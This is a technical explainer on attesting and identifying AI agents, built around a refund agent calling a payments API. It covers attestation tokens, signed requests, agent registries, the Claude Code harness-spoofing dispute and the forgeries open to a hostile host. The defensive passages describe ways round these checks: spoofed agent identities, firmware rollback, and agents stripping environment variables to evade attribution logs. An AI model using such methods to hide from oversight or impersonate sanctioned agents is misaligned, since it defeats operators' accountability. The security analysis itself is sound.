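| Whom the API must trust | The hardware maker, the verifier and the source of the reference values | The same parties, plus the issuer if it is separate from the verifier |
| When a withdrawn version loses access | At the next check | When the credential expires, unless the API acts sooner |

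The refund agent makes many small calls, so the exchange usually suits it better.

### OAuth client attestation

The IETF draft *OAuth 2.0 Attestation-Based Client Authentication* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026) turns this exchange into an OAuth mechanism. It defines a *client attester*, which examines a running copy of a program and signs a token containing that copy's public key. In version 12, from October 2026, the program can present the token both to an authorization server and to an API. The working group has reached consensus on the draft, but it is not yet a standard.

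The program sends the attester's token in a header named `OAuth-Client-Attestation`. Normally it also sends a proof, signed with its private key, in `OAuth-Client-Attestation-PoP`. The proof names the server it is for and contains a unique identifier, the time and, if the server supplied one, a challenge. The program can reuse the attester's token but makes a new proof for each request. To detect a repeated proof, the server can store the identifiers it has recently received. If the server doesn't store the challenges it issues, a challenge still shows that a proof is recent, but doesn't stop somebody from using the proof twice in the permitted period.

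This proof doesn't cover the request body or the operation. The draft also allows a DPoP proof, which adds the HTTP method and address. The 40-dollar amount needs separate protection with either proof.

Looker and colleagues leave open the most important question, which is what evidence the attester examines and how. They advise servers to rely on the attester's statements only as far as they trust the attester. They expect it to be the client's own backend, which here would belong to the refund agent's operator. The payments company would then still be relying on the operator's word for the version, though in a better format. A program without a backend may act as its own attester. To raise the limit for version 4.2.1 alone, the payments company should accept tokens only from an attester that it runs or has chosen.

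Looker and colleagues also set no maximum token lifetime. The sample token in their draft is valid for 24 years, presumably so that it keeps working in tests.

### Three ways to sign for a request

The agent now has an attested key and a credential containing it. It can use the key to authenticate the connection, sign a small proof token, or sign the HTTP request.

With mutual TLS, the agent proves once per connection that it holds the key, and the payments API treats every request on that connection as coming from that agent. If a load balancer terminates the agent's TLS connection, however, the API has to trust the load balancer to identify the agent.

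A WIMSE proof token avoids this problem. The agent signs it with the key named in its Workload Identity Token (WIT), and it contains:

- `aud`, the audience, which is the service that should accept the proof
- `exp`, the time when it expires
- `jti`, a unique identifier, which lets the API reject a second use
- `wth`, a hash of the WIT, which prevents anyone from pairing the proof with a different one

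The proof can also include hashes of other tokens, such as one that describes the customer's transaction. But none of the four fields is a digest of the request body, so a dishonest proxy that could read the request could change `amount=40.00` to `amount=4000.00` without invalidating the proof.

An HTTP message signature closes that gap. The agent signs selected parts of the request itself, which under the WIMSE rules must include the method, the path and query, a digest of the body, and the WIT. Kasselman and colleagues caution that the signed path does not include the server's name. If the agent signed a refund request for a test server without including that name, an attacker might be able to send the same request to the live server.

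| | Mutual TLS | WIMSE proof token | HTTP message signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent signs | The handshake | A short token | Parts of the request |
| Does it protect the refund amount from a proxy that can read it? | No | Not with the four fields above | Yes, through the body's digest |
| What happens behind a proxy | The API sees the proxy's key | The proof passes through | The signature passes through, but fails if the proxy rewrites a signed part |
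| Main weakness | Ends where the connection ends | Leaves the body unsigned | Leaves out anything the signer forgot to list |

Proof tokens and message signatures aren't tied to the encrypted channel, so someone who intercepts one may try to send it again. Short lifetimes, named audiences and unique identifiers limit such replays. An API can also require mutual TLS as far as the load balancer and a message signature that protects the request all the way to the code that handles refunds.

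### Cloud services that decide on measurements

Some cloud services already grant access according to a program's measurements. AWS's Key Management Service (KMS) stores encryption keys and decrypts data for callers that a policy permits. The policy can require a particular Nitro enclave image. Suppose the refund agent's operator has encrypted the agent's payments credential with a KMS key. This statement lets only the approved enclave image decrypt it:

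```
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Principal": {
    "AWS": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/refund-agent"
  },
  "Action": "kms:Decrypt",
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "StringEqualsIgnoreCase": {
      "kms:RecipientAttestation:ImageSha384": "61c2...8ad0"
    }
  }
}
```

`Principal` specifies which AWS role may request decryption, and `ImageSha384` is the enclave image's measurement (PCR0). A request must match both. The condition is useless if another statement lets the same role decrypt without it.

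The enclave puts a public key into its attestation document, and KMS encrypts its reply with that key. An attacker who relays the document receives a reply that only the enclave can read. Encrypting the reply doesn't protect a payments API, because the harm comes from paying a refund, not from revealing the reply. Before paying, the API needs to check that the attested key signed the request.

The policy lets the operator tie an ordinary payments credential to version 4.2.1 without the payments company changing anything. But the payments company can't see the policy, and whoever encrypted the credential once held it in readable form. If the operator later removes 4.2.1 from the policy, copies already running still have the decrypted credential in memory.

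Google's Confidential Space runs a container in a confidential virtual machine. Google's attestation service issues a signed token that includes the container's image digest, and a data owner can require a specific digest before Google Cloud grants access to the data. The token also lists the container's start-up arguments and environment variables, so a policy can deny access if someone starts the genuine image with a different command.

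### The refund request, field by field

At 10:00, the refund agent starts, generates its key and proves itself to a verifier that the payments company has chosen. It receives an attestation result, valid until 11:00, with its public key and image digest. The authority for `shop.example` gives it a WIT for the same key. At 10:01, it sends this request, with long values shortened:

```
POST /v1/refunds HTTP/1.1
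Host: api.payments.example
Workload-Identity-Token: eyJ0...
Attestation-Result: eyJh...
Content-Digest: sha-256=:mX7q...Y0=:
Signature-Input: wimse=("@method" "@authority"
  "@request-target" "content-digest"
  "workload-identity-token" "attestation-result");
  created=1791367260;expires=1791367320;nonce="k93f..."
Signature: wimse=:Rt5b...Q==:

order=1042&amount=40.00
```

(`Attestation-Result` is a made-up header name.) The payments API checks the parts as follows:

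| Part | Check | What the check prevents |
|---|---|---|
| WIT | The authority for `shop.example` signed it, it names the live refund agent, and it has not expired | A caller with no name from the operator |
| Attestation result | The chosen verifier signed it, it gives the digest for 4.2.1, and it has not expired | An altered or unapproved version |
| Public key in each | The two keys are identical | Pairing one program's name with another program's evidence |
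| `Signature` | It is valid under that key | Use of copied tokens |
| `@method`, `@authority`, `@request-target` | They match the request that arrived | Reuse for another operation or at the test server |
| `Content-Digest` | It matches the body that arrived | A change to the order or the amount |
| `created`, `expires` | The current time falls between them | Use of an old request |
| `nonce` | The API has not seen it in the last minute | Paying the same refund twice |

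Remembering the nonces is cheap. An API that handles 1,000 requests a second has to keep 60,000 of them for a one-minute period.

The copy without a spending limit now fails. It can generate its own key, and it may get the live name if the operator's SPIRE entry omits the image digest. But the verifier will not issue a result that pairs the copy's key with the digest for 4.2.1. If the copy attaches the genuine agent's result instead, the key in that result won't match the copy's key.

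### A version withdrawn at 10:05

Suppose someone finds a serious fault in 4.2.1, and the verifier stops approving it at 10:05. The refund agent still has the one-hour result from 10:00. If the API checks only the signature and the expiry time, the withdrawn version keeps its access for

10:00 + 60 minutes − 10:05 = 55 minutes.

At one 40-dollar refund a second, 55 minutes allows 3,300 refunds, or 132,000 dollars. If each refund were at the higher limit of 4,000 dollars, the potential loss would be 13.2 million dollars.

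Exchanging one credential for another can extend this period. An agent might present its result to an authorization server at 10:59 and receive an access token that lasts another hour.

| Arrangement | Access ends | Time after withdrawal | 40-dollar refunds at one a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour result | 11:00 | 55 minutes | 132,000 dollars |
| Ten-minute result | 10:10 | 5 minutes | 12,000 dollars |
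| One-hour result, exchanged at 10:59 for a one-hour token | 11:59 | 114 minutes | 273,600 dollars |
| API blocks the digest for 4.2.1 at 10:05 | 10:05 | None | None |

The authorization server can avoid the third case by giving the access token the same expiry time as the result. The ten-minute figure also assumes favorable timing. A result issued just before 10:05 would last until almost 10:15. If the withdrawal reached the verifier late, the verifier could keep issuing new results until it arrived.

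Blocking the digest works best, but the API must receive the digest for this to be possible. If the credential contains only the agent's name, the payments company has to block every version under that name, including a repaired 4.2.2. If the company checks credentials only when a connection starts, it should also close open connections. In TLSLatch, for example, the decision made at the start of a connection applies to all later requests on it.

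Under the OAuth draft, the API can also start rejecting all attestations issued before 10:05, with the error `use_fresh_attestation`. Sound versions get a new token and continue, while version 4.2.1 gets none. This relies on accurate issue times, but Looker and colleagues recommend that attesters randomise or round those times, for instance down to midnight, so that servers can't use them to track people. A token issued at 10:06 would then look as old as one issued at 10:00, and the API would reject both.

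## Telling sanctioned agents from unregistered copies

The payments company can now check that version 4.2.1 of the refund agent signed a request, but it still doesn't know whose copy signed it. If the agent program is open source, a stranger can run it on a rented machine, and a developer at the company may have left a second copy running after a test. The company has approved only one deployment, the *sanctioned agent*. The others are *unregistered copies*, and they can pass many of the same checks.

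### What registration adds

An organisation registers an agent when it records the deployment, puts someone in charge of it and approves it for a particular use. The payments company might keep this entry:

```
deployment:  spiffe://shop.example/agents/refund/live
owner:       Refunds team, shop.example
code:        sha256:9b1c...e07f (version 4.2.1)
permission:  refunds up to 4000.00
status:      active, review by 2027-01-31
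```

The payments company checks the deployment name against the caller's platform identity, and the digest against the caller's attestation result. The owner is the team to contact when a refund looks wrong.

An entry covers a deployment, which may consist of many processes. For example, the company might run twelve copies of the agent in December to handle gift returns. All twelve are sanctioned because the platform started them under the registered name. If a developer starts another copy from the same image on a laptop, that copy is unsanctioned.

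An operator needs an inventory of its agents before it can tell anyone else which ones it runs. Kurtz and Krawiecka report that machine identities, such as service accounts and API tokens, outnumber human ones in large organisations by more than 80 to 1, and that most organisations can't say what their AI systems can access. An unregistered agent may therefore be a forgotten experiment rather than an attack. The payments company should refuse it the higher limit either way.

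### Four kinds of unregistered caller

A request that claims to come from the refund agent can be false in several ways:

- **Exact copy:** an outsider runs the unaltered 4.2.1 image on a rented machine.
- **Altered build:** an employee with deployment rights removes the spending limit and starts the result in the live namespace, under the agent's usual name.
- **Imitator:** an outsider writes a different program that sends "refund-agent/4.2.1" in its User-Agent header.
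- **Stolen credential:** a thief copies the agent's token from a log and uses it in a script.

The table shows which checks would expose each caller if the payments company used one check at a time and trusted whoever performed it.

| Check | Exact copy | Altered build | Imitator | Stolen credential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name that the caller sends | No | No | No | No |
| Publisher's signature on the files | No | Yes, if the employee cannot sign releases | Yes | Only if the thief runs unsigned code |
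| Code measurement | No | Yes | Yes | Only if the thief runs different code |
| Platform identity without a code selector | Yes | No | Yes | No, if the credential is a bearer token |
| Key bound to the credential | No | No | No | Yes, unless the thief also has the key |

A bound key proves little by itself because any program can generate one. It shows that the issuer gave the credential to this caller, so its value depends on what the issuer checked. Platform identity exposes the imitator only because it runs outside the company's systems. If an employee started the imitator in the live namespace, the platform would give it the agent's name, as it does with the altered build.

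### Why an exact copy passes a code check

A digest depends only on the files. If the stranger's files are identical to the company's, then

SHA-256(stranger's files) = SHA-256(company's files).

Any other check that takes only the code as input has the same limit, since identical copies give identical results. Better hardware doesn't help either, because a genuine AMD processor in the stranger's rented machine will sign an accurate report that version 4.2.1 is running there.

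Platform identity has the opposite blind spot. Without a code selector, it gives the altered build the live agent's name.

| | Approved code | Other code |
|---|---|---|
| **Registered deployment** | Sanctioned agent | Altered build, which only a code check exposes |
| **Anywhere else** | Exact copy, which only platform identity exposes | Imitator, which either check exposes |

The payments company therefore needs both kinds of evidence, tied to the same public key, even if the operator's SPIRE entry includes a digest.

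The registry should also list approved pairs of deployment and digest. Suppose the payments company has approved version 4.2.1 for the live deployment and an experimental version 4.3.0 for the test deployment. Separate lists of names and digests would let 4.3.0 pass in the live deployment, because the deployment's name and the version's digest would each appear on a list, but a list of pairs would not.

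An exact copy isn't always a problem. A stranger who runs the open-source agent under their own account and name is just another customer. Rules that grant permissions based on code alone, such as "anyone running 4.2.1 may refund up to $4,000", are dangerous because the stranger could run the same code on invented orders.

Pairs don't catch every copy either. If an employee starts an extra instance of version 4.2.1 in the live namespace, under the right service account, both checks pass and the copy in effect joins the registered deployment. To detect it, the company would have to notice that thirteen instances were running instead of the expected twelve, or find the extra instance in its deployment records.

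### Self-asserted descriptions in OAuth

OAuth already has fields for a program's name and version. Under RFC 7591, a 2015 standard, a program can register itself with an authorization server by sending a description:

```
{
  "client_name": "Refund agent",
  "software_id": "4b1d7c2e-...",
  "software_version": "4.2.1"
}
```

The `software_id` stays the same for every copy of the program, and `software_version` should change with each release. The server replies with a `client_id` for the new client. This is "registration" in a much weaker sense, because the server may accept anyone who sends a well-formed description, including an imitator who copies the real program's description.

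RFC 7591 allows a *software statement*, in which a publisher or another trusted party signs a description of the client software. The signature prevents an imitator from making up the values in the description. But every copy of the software can carry the same statement, so it doesn't show that the program presenting it is that software.

A newer IETF draft replaces the server's `client_id` with a web address. The publisher puts a description, called a *client metadata document*, at that address, and the authorization server fetches it. This saves the publisher from registering with every server, and it shows that whoever controls the address wrote the description. The document can also contain a public key. If the refund agent signs with the matching private key, the server can verify that the agent holds a key the publisher listed.

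A private key works well for identifying an agent that runs on the operator's own servers, but poorly for a program that millions of people install on laptops, because a key shipped with every copy would not stay private. If the program has no key, a different program can claim its address.

### Signed requests from web agents

Many agents visit websites whose owners have never dealt with them, so there is no account or contract to rely on. The IETF's Web Bot Auth working group is developing a way for such agents to sign their requests. Its first outline was Meunier (2025), *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic Architecture*. The current version, from September 2026, is *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* by Meunier and Major (2026), who work at Cloudflare and Google. It works like this:

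1. The agent's provider publishes a set of public keys at an HTTPS address.
2. The agent puts this address in a `Signature-Agent` header and signs the request, including the header.
3. The website fetches the keys from the address and checks the signature.
4. The website can then log, limit or block requests by address, as many sites now do by IP address.

The address is only a claim until the website has fetched the keys. After that, a valid signature proves that someone with a key from that address signed the covered parts of the request. Meunier and Major state that the signature doesn't identify the operator, show that the agent is harmless or authorize anything. If the provider uses the standard location for its keys, the address identifies a whole domain, and the domain's operator vouches for the keys. Other addresses prove less, because many people may publish files on the same host.

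A Web Bot Auth signature shows that the caller has access to the signing key, not which code it is running. An altered build with the key can still produce valid signatures, and an exact copy without the key can't sign for the original's address. Web Bot Auth therefore separates callers much like platform identity based on where software runs.

The minimum signature is also too weak for refunds. It has to cover the website's name but not the method, path or body. Anyone who captured a signed request could reuse its signature for a different request to the same site until it expired, and Meunier and Major recommend a maximum of 24 hours. An agent can also sign a digest of the body, but they don't require this because most automated traffic only fetches pages. A payments API would have to require it.

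Withdrawing a key also takes time, because websites may keep using a stored copy of the published set after the provider removes the key. The sample response in the draft allows storage for 86,400 seconds, so a stolen key could work for another day.

A companion draft by Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier proposes a public registry of these agents. The registry lists the addresses where agents publish their keys but not the keys, so each website still fetches the current ones. This helps websites find agents that want to be recognized, but it can't stop an agent from abandoning an address with a bad reputation and setting up another.

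| Mechanism | What it establishes about the operator | What it establishes about the code |
|---|---|---|
| `software_id` and `software_version` | Nothing | What the caller claims |
| Signed software statement | Who vouched for the description | How that party describes the product, not what is running |
| Client metadata document | Who controls the web address, if the caller proves it holds a listed key | Nothing beyond the description |
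| Web Bot Auth signature | Which address published the caller's key | Nothing |

### Agents on an engineer's laptop

A coding agent on a laptop often acts with its user's permissions. If a storage folder disappears from the company's AWS account, the log may show only that it was deleted with an engineer's credentials. *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation* (Steele, 2026) shows how to record whether an agent was involved.

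The demonstration relies on Apple's App Attest, which lets an app's server check that a request comes from an unmodified copy of the app. Apple introduced it for phones with iOS 14 to reduce fraud through hacked apps (MacRumors, 2020). The app creates a key in the Secure Enclave, a separate security processor, and obtains an attestation for it. The app can then use the key to sign statements to its server. Apple brought App Attest to Macs in 2026 with macOS 27.

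Steele published the demonstration on 1 December 2026. It has these steps:

1. A coding agent starts an AWS command-line tool. The agent leaves its name and session number in environment variables, which are settings that a program passes to the programs it starts. Claude Code, for instance, sets `CLAUDE_CODE_SESSION_ID`.
2. The AWS tool asks a small program, the credential helper, for credentials.
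3. The helper looks for the variables and reports what it found to an identity provider that Steele built. App Attest makes it possible to verify that the report comes from a genuine copy of the helper.
4. The identity provider issues a signed token with the user's name, the agent's name and the session. AWS copies these into its activity log, CloudTrail.

In the sample log entry, the user is "aidan", the agent is "amp" (a coding agent) and the field `agent_evidence` contains "env". An investigator can tell from "env" that the agent's name came from environment variables.

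App Attest verifies only that the helper is genuine. If an agent removed its variables before starting the AWS tool, a genuine helper would correctly report finding none. Steele calls the detection "best-effort" and says the design is meant to improve operations, not to impose security restrictions. Engineers can still trace mistakes by agents that leave their variables in place, which are probably the more common problem.

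Steele also suggests that AWS policies could allow a person to read certain files but refuse an agent working for that person. Such a rule would stop only agents that identify themselves. Requiring proof that a person is present would be safer for sensitive files, and Steele mentions Touch ID, Apple's fingerprint check, as a possible addition.

The software is a sketch. An AI wrote all of the code, and Steele did not review it closely. App Attest is also limited on Macs, where app extensions can't use it, according to an Apple engineer in the Apple Developer Forums thread *AppAttest for MacOS27*.

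### The dispute over Claude Code

Claude Code is a coding agent made by Anthropic, which also runs the language model behind it. Customers can pay a flat monthly fee for the model or pay for each use through the API. In early 2026, other agent programs were presenting themselves as Claude Code so that their users could run them on the flat fee. Of the four cases, these programs were imitators, but their users were paying customers with valid logins.

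In January, Anthropic engineer Thariq Shihipar announced that the company had "tightened our safeguards against spoofing the Claude Code harness", according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third party harnesses*. (A harness is an agent program.) The change affected users of OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. Shihipar said that other programs caused errors and usage patterns that Anthropic could not diagnose. PiunikaWeb's *Anthropic reportedly blocking non official Claude API connections* (2026) reported that their traffic lacked the diagnostic data that Claude Code sends, which complicated debugging, rate limits and support. Anthropic's systems banned some accounts by mistake, but by 10 January, Shihipar said the company had lifted all the known bans.

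Developers suspected the main reason was cost. VentureBeat quoted a Hacker News commenter who wrote that a month of Claude Code could easily use more than $1,000 worth of the model at API prices. The Max subscription cost $200 a month. David Heinemeier Hansson, the creator of the web framework Ruby on Rails, called the block "very customer hostile". Another developer thought it was gentle, since Anthropic could have closed accounts or billed people for past use.

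Anthropic itself cited capacity in April. On 3 April, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, wrote that subscriptions would stop covering outside tools such as OpenClaw, an open-source agent, the next day. (The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* (2026) gives the date as 5 April.) Customers could still use these tools by paying extra or with an API key. Cherny said subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools". Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw and had since joined OpenAI, objected that Anthropic had copied popular features into its closed product and then locked out open source, according to The Indian Express' *‘First they copy…’ OpenClaw creator hits back at Anthropic policy charging extra* (2026). Cherny replied that the reasons were engineering constraints, and pointed out that he had contributed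 improvements to OpenClaw himself.

The policy kept changing. In May, Anthropic planned to bring outside tools back under a separate monthly credit, but customers complained about that too, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026). Anthropic paused the plan on 15 June. Its *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) says that use through third-party apps still counts towards subscription limits "for now", which seems to contradict the April announcement. On 7 October, Anthropic added API credits to some plans but did not change the subscription rules.

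The written terms are stricter. Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* bars outside developers from offering Claude subscription logins in their own products or routing requests through subscribers' credentials. It also bars businesses that include Claude Code in a product from modifying it.

Anthropic's reasons differ in how much they depend on knowing which program is calling. Engineers diagnosing a fault need to know which code produced the error. Managing capacity mostly doesn't require this, since Anthropic could limit each subscriber's total use regardless of the program. For capacity, it needs to identify the program only if it wants to charge less for use through its own software.

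Keeping code secret does little to help tell programs apart. On 30 March, Anthropic accidentally published a file that revealed more than 512,000 lines of Claude Code's source, according to *Inside Claude Code*. The code included a feature called "client attestation", which adds a computed value to a request so the server can check that Claude Code sent it. Software on the customer's own machine computes that value, unlike a TPM quote, which a security chip signs.

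### Who may forbid a modified program

Attestation lets a service refuse any program that it hasn't approved, including one that the user has modified for good reasons. Critics objected to this in the early 2000s, when computer makers began promoting TPMs as part of "trusted computing". Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, called it "treacherous computing" because it can secure a machine against its owner. The computer scientist Ross Anderson warned that it could lock customers in to a product. For example, a word processor could encrypt documents so that only approved software could open them, and a law firm with thousands of such documents would find it very hard to switch to a competing word processor.

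Some critics proposed *owner override*, which would let a machine's owner choose what it attests. A user could then run a modified browser and have the machine report the standard one. Supporters of trusted computing answered that this would make attestation worthless to everyone else, since the payments company could no longer believe any report from a machine whose owner wanted to mislead it. They were right, and the conflict has no technical solution, because a stranger can rely on a report only if the owner can't change it.

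In 2023, Google engineers proposed Web Environment Integrity to help websites detect bots and fraud. It would have let a website ask a visitor's browser for a signed token in which a third party, such as the operating system's maker, vouched for the device and software. Mozilla and other browser makers objected that websites could use the tokens to shut out new browsers, unusual operating systems and modified software.

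The engineers had considered withholding the token at random from a small share of honest visitors as a safeguard. At 5%, a website with a million honest visitors would receive no token from 50,000 of them. The website could still estimate how much of its traffic was fraudulent, but blocking everyone without a token would turn away real customers. The safeguard would also have made tokens much less useful for stopping individual cases of fraud. Google dropped the proposal in November 2023.

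A service that is liable for what a program does has a legitimate interest in knowing which program it is. If a modified refund agent pays $4,000 to a thief, the payments company may have to cover the loss, even though it didn't choose the modification. Modified programs can also spoil an online game for other players, who have no way to inspect them.

This reply is strongest when a service requires attestation only for an additional privilege and leaves ordinary access open to unattested callers. The payments company can require attestation for $4,000 refunds and accept $40 refund requests from any program with a valid credential. Its customers are businesses that attest their own servers under a contract, and they can decline the higher limit. The reply is weaker when a dominant service requires attestation for any access, or when the service sells a program that competes with those it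 excludes. Anthropic's case is in between because it sells its own agent program but lets developers use any program with an API key if they pay the higher price.

### Attestation without a traceable machine

Attestation can also threaten privacy. A TPM's endorsement key is unique to the chip, so if a laptop sent it to every service, the services could compare records and track its user across all of them.

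An early remedy placed a trusted authority between the chip and the service. The chip uses its endorsement key to prove to the authority that it is genuine, and the authority certifies a new attestation key that doesn't reveal which chip it belongs to. But the authority has to be available whenever a machine needs a new key, and it could tell a service which chip each key belongs to.

*Direct anonymous attestation*, which Brickell, Camenisch and Chen published in 2004, removes that second weakness. An issuer checks the chip once and certifies a secret number *f* inside it, without learning *f*. The chip can later give a service a *zero-knowledge proof* that it holds a certified secret, without revealing which one. The service learns that the report comes from some genuine chip.

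The chip can also send a pseudonym, so that a service can recognise a returning machine:

*N* = *b*<sup>*f*</sup> mod *p*

Here *b* is a number derived from the service's name, *p* is a large prime number, and "mod" means the remainder after division. Suppose *p* is 23 and a chip's secret is 6. If the payments API's number is 4, the chip's pseudonym there is the remainder when 4<sup>6</sup> = 4,096 is divided by 23, which is 2. At a shop whose number is 9, the pseudonym is the remainder when 9<sup>6</sup> = 531,441 is divided by 23, which is 3. The payments API receives 2 every time, so it can limit how many refunds this machine requests. With numbers of realistic size, the API and the shop have no practical way to determine that the two pseudonyms belong to the same chip.

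Pseudonyms also help exclude broken chips. If someone extracts the secret 6 from a chip and publishes it, the payments API can calculate the pseudonym 2 and reject requests that use it. If a chip uses a new random *b* each time, even a single service can't link the chip's visits, so it can't count them.

Anonymous attestation addresses only part of the privacy objection. The measurements still describe the machine's software, and an unusual combination of versions may point to one person. Logging in to an account identifies the user anyway. Anonymity also does not address the complaint about freedom, because a service can still reject an anonymous machine for running a modified program.

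Anonymity isn't very useful for the refund agent, since the company wants the payments company to know whose agent is calling. It matters more for an agent that compares prices or reads medical websites for one person. Meunier and Major leave anonymous authentication out of their protocol, Web Bot Auth, and recommend using something else for agents that need to stay anonymous.

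## What an attacker who controls the host can forge

All the checks so far start with something on the agent's host. A daemon there fetches the refund agent's name, the agent's private key sits in memory there, and a chip there signs the measurements. Someone with enough control over the machine can therefore produce proofs that look genuine. How much they can forge depends on what they control:

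- **Same account:** another program that runs under the agent's user account.
- **Root:** administrator rights over the operating system in which the agent runs.
- **Hypervisor:** the layer beneath that operating system, which a cloud operator normally controls.
- **Physical possession:** the ability to open the machine and attach equipment to it.
- **Issuer, verifier or build system:** a system elsewhere whose statements the payments company accepts.

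Each kind of access to the machine usually includes the ones listed before it. Someone who controls an issuer, a verifier or a build system may not need access to the machine.

### Another program under the same account

On an engineer's laptop, a coding agent, the browser and every downloaded utility usually run under the engineer's user account. Operating systems isolate users from each other much better than they isolate one user's programs from each other.

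A program running under the refund agent's account can read any file the agent can, so it can copy a static API key or a token from a configuration file. On many systems it can also access the agent's memory as a debugger would, either to read a private key or to change the agent so that the genuine process sends a false request. If a security chip holds the key, the program can't copy it but may still be able to use the chip to produce signatures.

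An ordinary program can't change what the kernel records about a process, such as its file path or its container. A SPIRE entry that matches only the user account would give the refund agent's name to another program running under the same account. An entry that also matches the file path would exclude that program, unless it had taken over the agent's own process. This assumes that the kernel keeps programs apart. If the company gives the refund agent its own account and container, a neighbouring program would have to exploit a flaw in the kernel or the container system to reach it.

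### Root on the machine

SPIRE's node daemon gets its information about other programs on the host only from the kernel and the kubelet. An attacker with root controls both, and so can make a script look like the refund agent. Requiring a specific image digest in the registration entry doesn't help, because the daemon gets the running container's digest through the same operating system.

Root can also steal workloads' credentials without deceiving the daemon, by reading them and their private keys from the daemon's memory. Cappos, Gilman and colleagues explain in *Scrutinizing SPIRE to Sensibly Strengthen SPIFFE Security (Part One)* that the daemon fetches credentials for all the workloads its machine may host before they request them, so that a server failure doesn't leave them without any.

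Root can therefore act as any workload that the server allows on that machine, including one that isn't running. In 2026, Unit 42, the research group at security company Palo Alto Networks, confirmed that root on a machine can obtain the identities of the other workloads there, though it had not seen attackers do so.

An attacker with root on this machine can't get identities that the company has scheduled on other machines. The server never sent them to this machine, and the attacker can't make new ones because only the server holds the signing keys. The attacker could use the daemon's own certificate to request more, but the server would sign only for entries that apply to this machine.

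How the company writes its entries determines how many agent identities an attacker with root on one machine can get. Suppose the company has 40 machines and 200 agent identities. If every entry applies to every machine, the attacker gets all 200. If each machine may host only five of the identities, the attacker gets five.

An attacker with root can't erase digests already in a TPM, so they can't hide an altered kernel that the machine loaded at start-up. But they can later change the refund agent in memory without affecting the quote. An attacker who gains root before the agent starts can also launch an altered copy and send the TPM the digest for version 4.2.1, and the TPM will sign the result.

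When an agent runs in a confidential virtual machine, an attacker with root inside that machine is within the protected memory and has all the powers just described. An attacker with root on the physical host is outside the protected memory, in the same position as the hypervisor.

### The hypervisor, with and without a TEE

Without a TEE, a hypervisor can read and change a virtual machine's memory, so the cloud operator that controls it can do everything root can without logging in. The operator can often forge a quote as well, because many virtual machines use a virtual TPM that the hypervisor runs, and whoever runs the TPM can read its keys. The payments company then relies on the cloud operator's honesty.

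A TEE removes most of these powers. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never receives, so an administrator who reads that memory sees only ciphertext. AMD's processors also keep a table of which virtual machine owns each page of memory, and use it to stop the hypervisor from swapping pages undetected.

The refund agent's private key and spending limit should therefore stay protected even if the host operating system is hostile. The host can still start an altered copy, but the chip won't sign a report that gives the copy the approved measurements. *Annex C Threat Model* (2026), a public draft from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, similarly assumes an attacker with full control of the hypervisor, host operating system, network and disks, and expects a TEE to protect confidentiality and integrity but not availability. It also assumes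 that the chip works as its maker specifies.

Chips sometimes fail to keep out an attacker who controls the host. In May 2026, AMD (2026) disclosed a missing lock on some hardware registers that could let a host administrator run code on the AMD Secure Processor, the core that signs attestation reports. An older flaw let an administrator load malicious microcode, the processor's internal instructions. AMD released fixes for both flaws and says a virtual machine can check the attestation report to see whether its host has the microcode fix.

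Such a check works only if an administrator can't run old firmware and report a newer version. AMD therefore makes the signing key depend on the firmware version. The chip contains a secret seed, and each older version gets a value that the chip has hashed one more time. In simplified form:

*S*<sub>255</sub> = the chip's secret seed

*S*<sub>*v*−1</sub> = Hash(*S*<sub>*v*</sub>)

Firmware version 18 receives *S*<sub>18</sub>. It can hash that value again to get *S*<sub>17</sub>, but it can't run the hash backwards to get *S*<sub>21</sub>. If the payments company's verifier requires at least version 21, an attacker who has broken version 18 can't sign an acceptable report.

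Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, recovered the seed from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. They needed only the kind of software access a host administrator has. Anyone with the seed can compute the key for every version, then sign a report that claims version 23 and any measurements they like.

AMD disputes that this attack calls for action. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* describes the first step as a legacy problem that was mitigated in 2021 and is impossible on newer firmware. According to Shen and Qin, AMD's internal expert thought the rest needed no action because it depends on that first step. This seems a poor answer for SEV-SNP, because the host administrator chooses which firmware the machine starts with and can reinstall the old version. The versioned keys were meant to make such a rollback visible. Shen and Qin demonstrated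 the attack only on Milan, so a verifier could refuse evidence from Milan machines for the $4,000 limit and accept evidence from newer generations.

A host can also watch a protected program from outside, for example by observing which parts of memory it uses and when. In *TDXRay* (2026), a response to one study of such *side channels*, AMD says the study found no new vulnerability in its products and advises developers to use constant-time algorithms, which take equally long whatever the secret is. The reviewer of version 4.2.1 should therefore check how its signing library handles the private key, because a host that learns the key this way can sign as the agent.

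### What the host controls when the TEE holds

Even if the chip has no flaws and the refund agent runs unaltered in a confidential virtual machine, a hostile host controls almost everything around that virtual machine.

The agent reads orders from a database. If the host's administrator also controls that database, they can forge the agent's inputs by adding invented orders, and the genuine version 4.2.1 will request refunds on them. Encrypting the connection to the database doesn't prevent this, because the attacker controls the database itself.

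The host also supplies tables that describe the virtual machine's hardware, and these can contain small programs for the guest's kernel to run. Shen and Qin cite work from 2025 in which a malicious host used these programs to run its own code in the kernel. The attack worked because the start-up measurement didn't include the tables. It is more serious than supplying false data because it defeats the TEE's protection, so the payments company should ask whether the measurements cover these tables.

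The host carries all of the agent's network messages and can delay or discard any of them. Suppose the payments API pays a $40 refund for a kettle, order 1042, and the host discards the API's reply. The agent may conclude that the request failed and sign a new one with a new nonce. Both the signature and the nonce are valid, so the customer gets $80 unless the API detects that it has already refunded the order.

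A host can also withhold unfavorable reports, such as one showing that an intruder has altered the kernel. MITRE therefore recommends regular signed status messages. If one doesn't arrive in time, the verifier treats the machine as untrusted.

An attacker who controls the host can forge the time it gives an agent, which may lead the agent to accept an expired certificate or put the wrong time on a request. AMD offers a protected time counter called Secure TSC, but AMD's *SEV-SNP Firmware Vulnerabilities* describes a bug that let a privileged attacker give a virtual machine an incorrect counter value even with Secure TSC on. AMD has issued updates for the bug. In any case, the payments API should check expiry times against its own clock.

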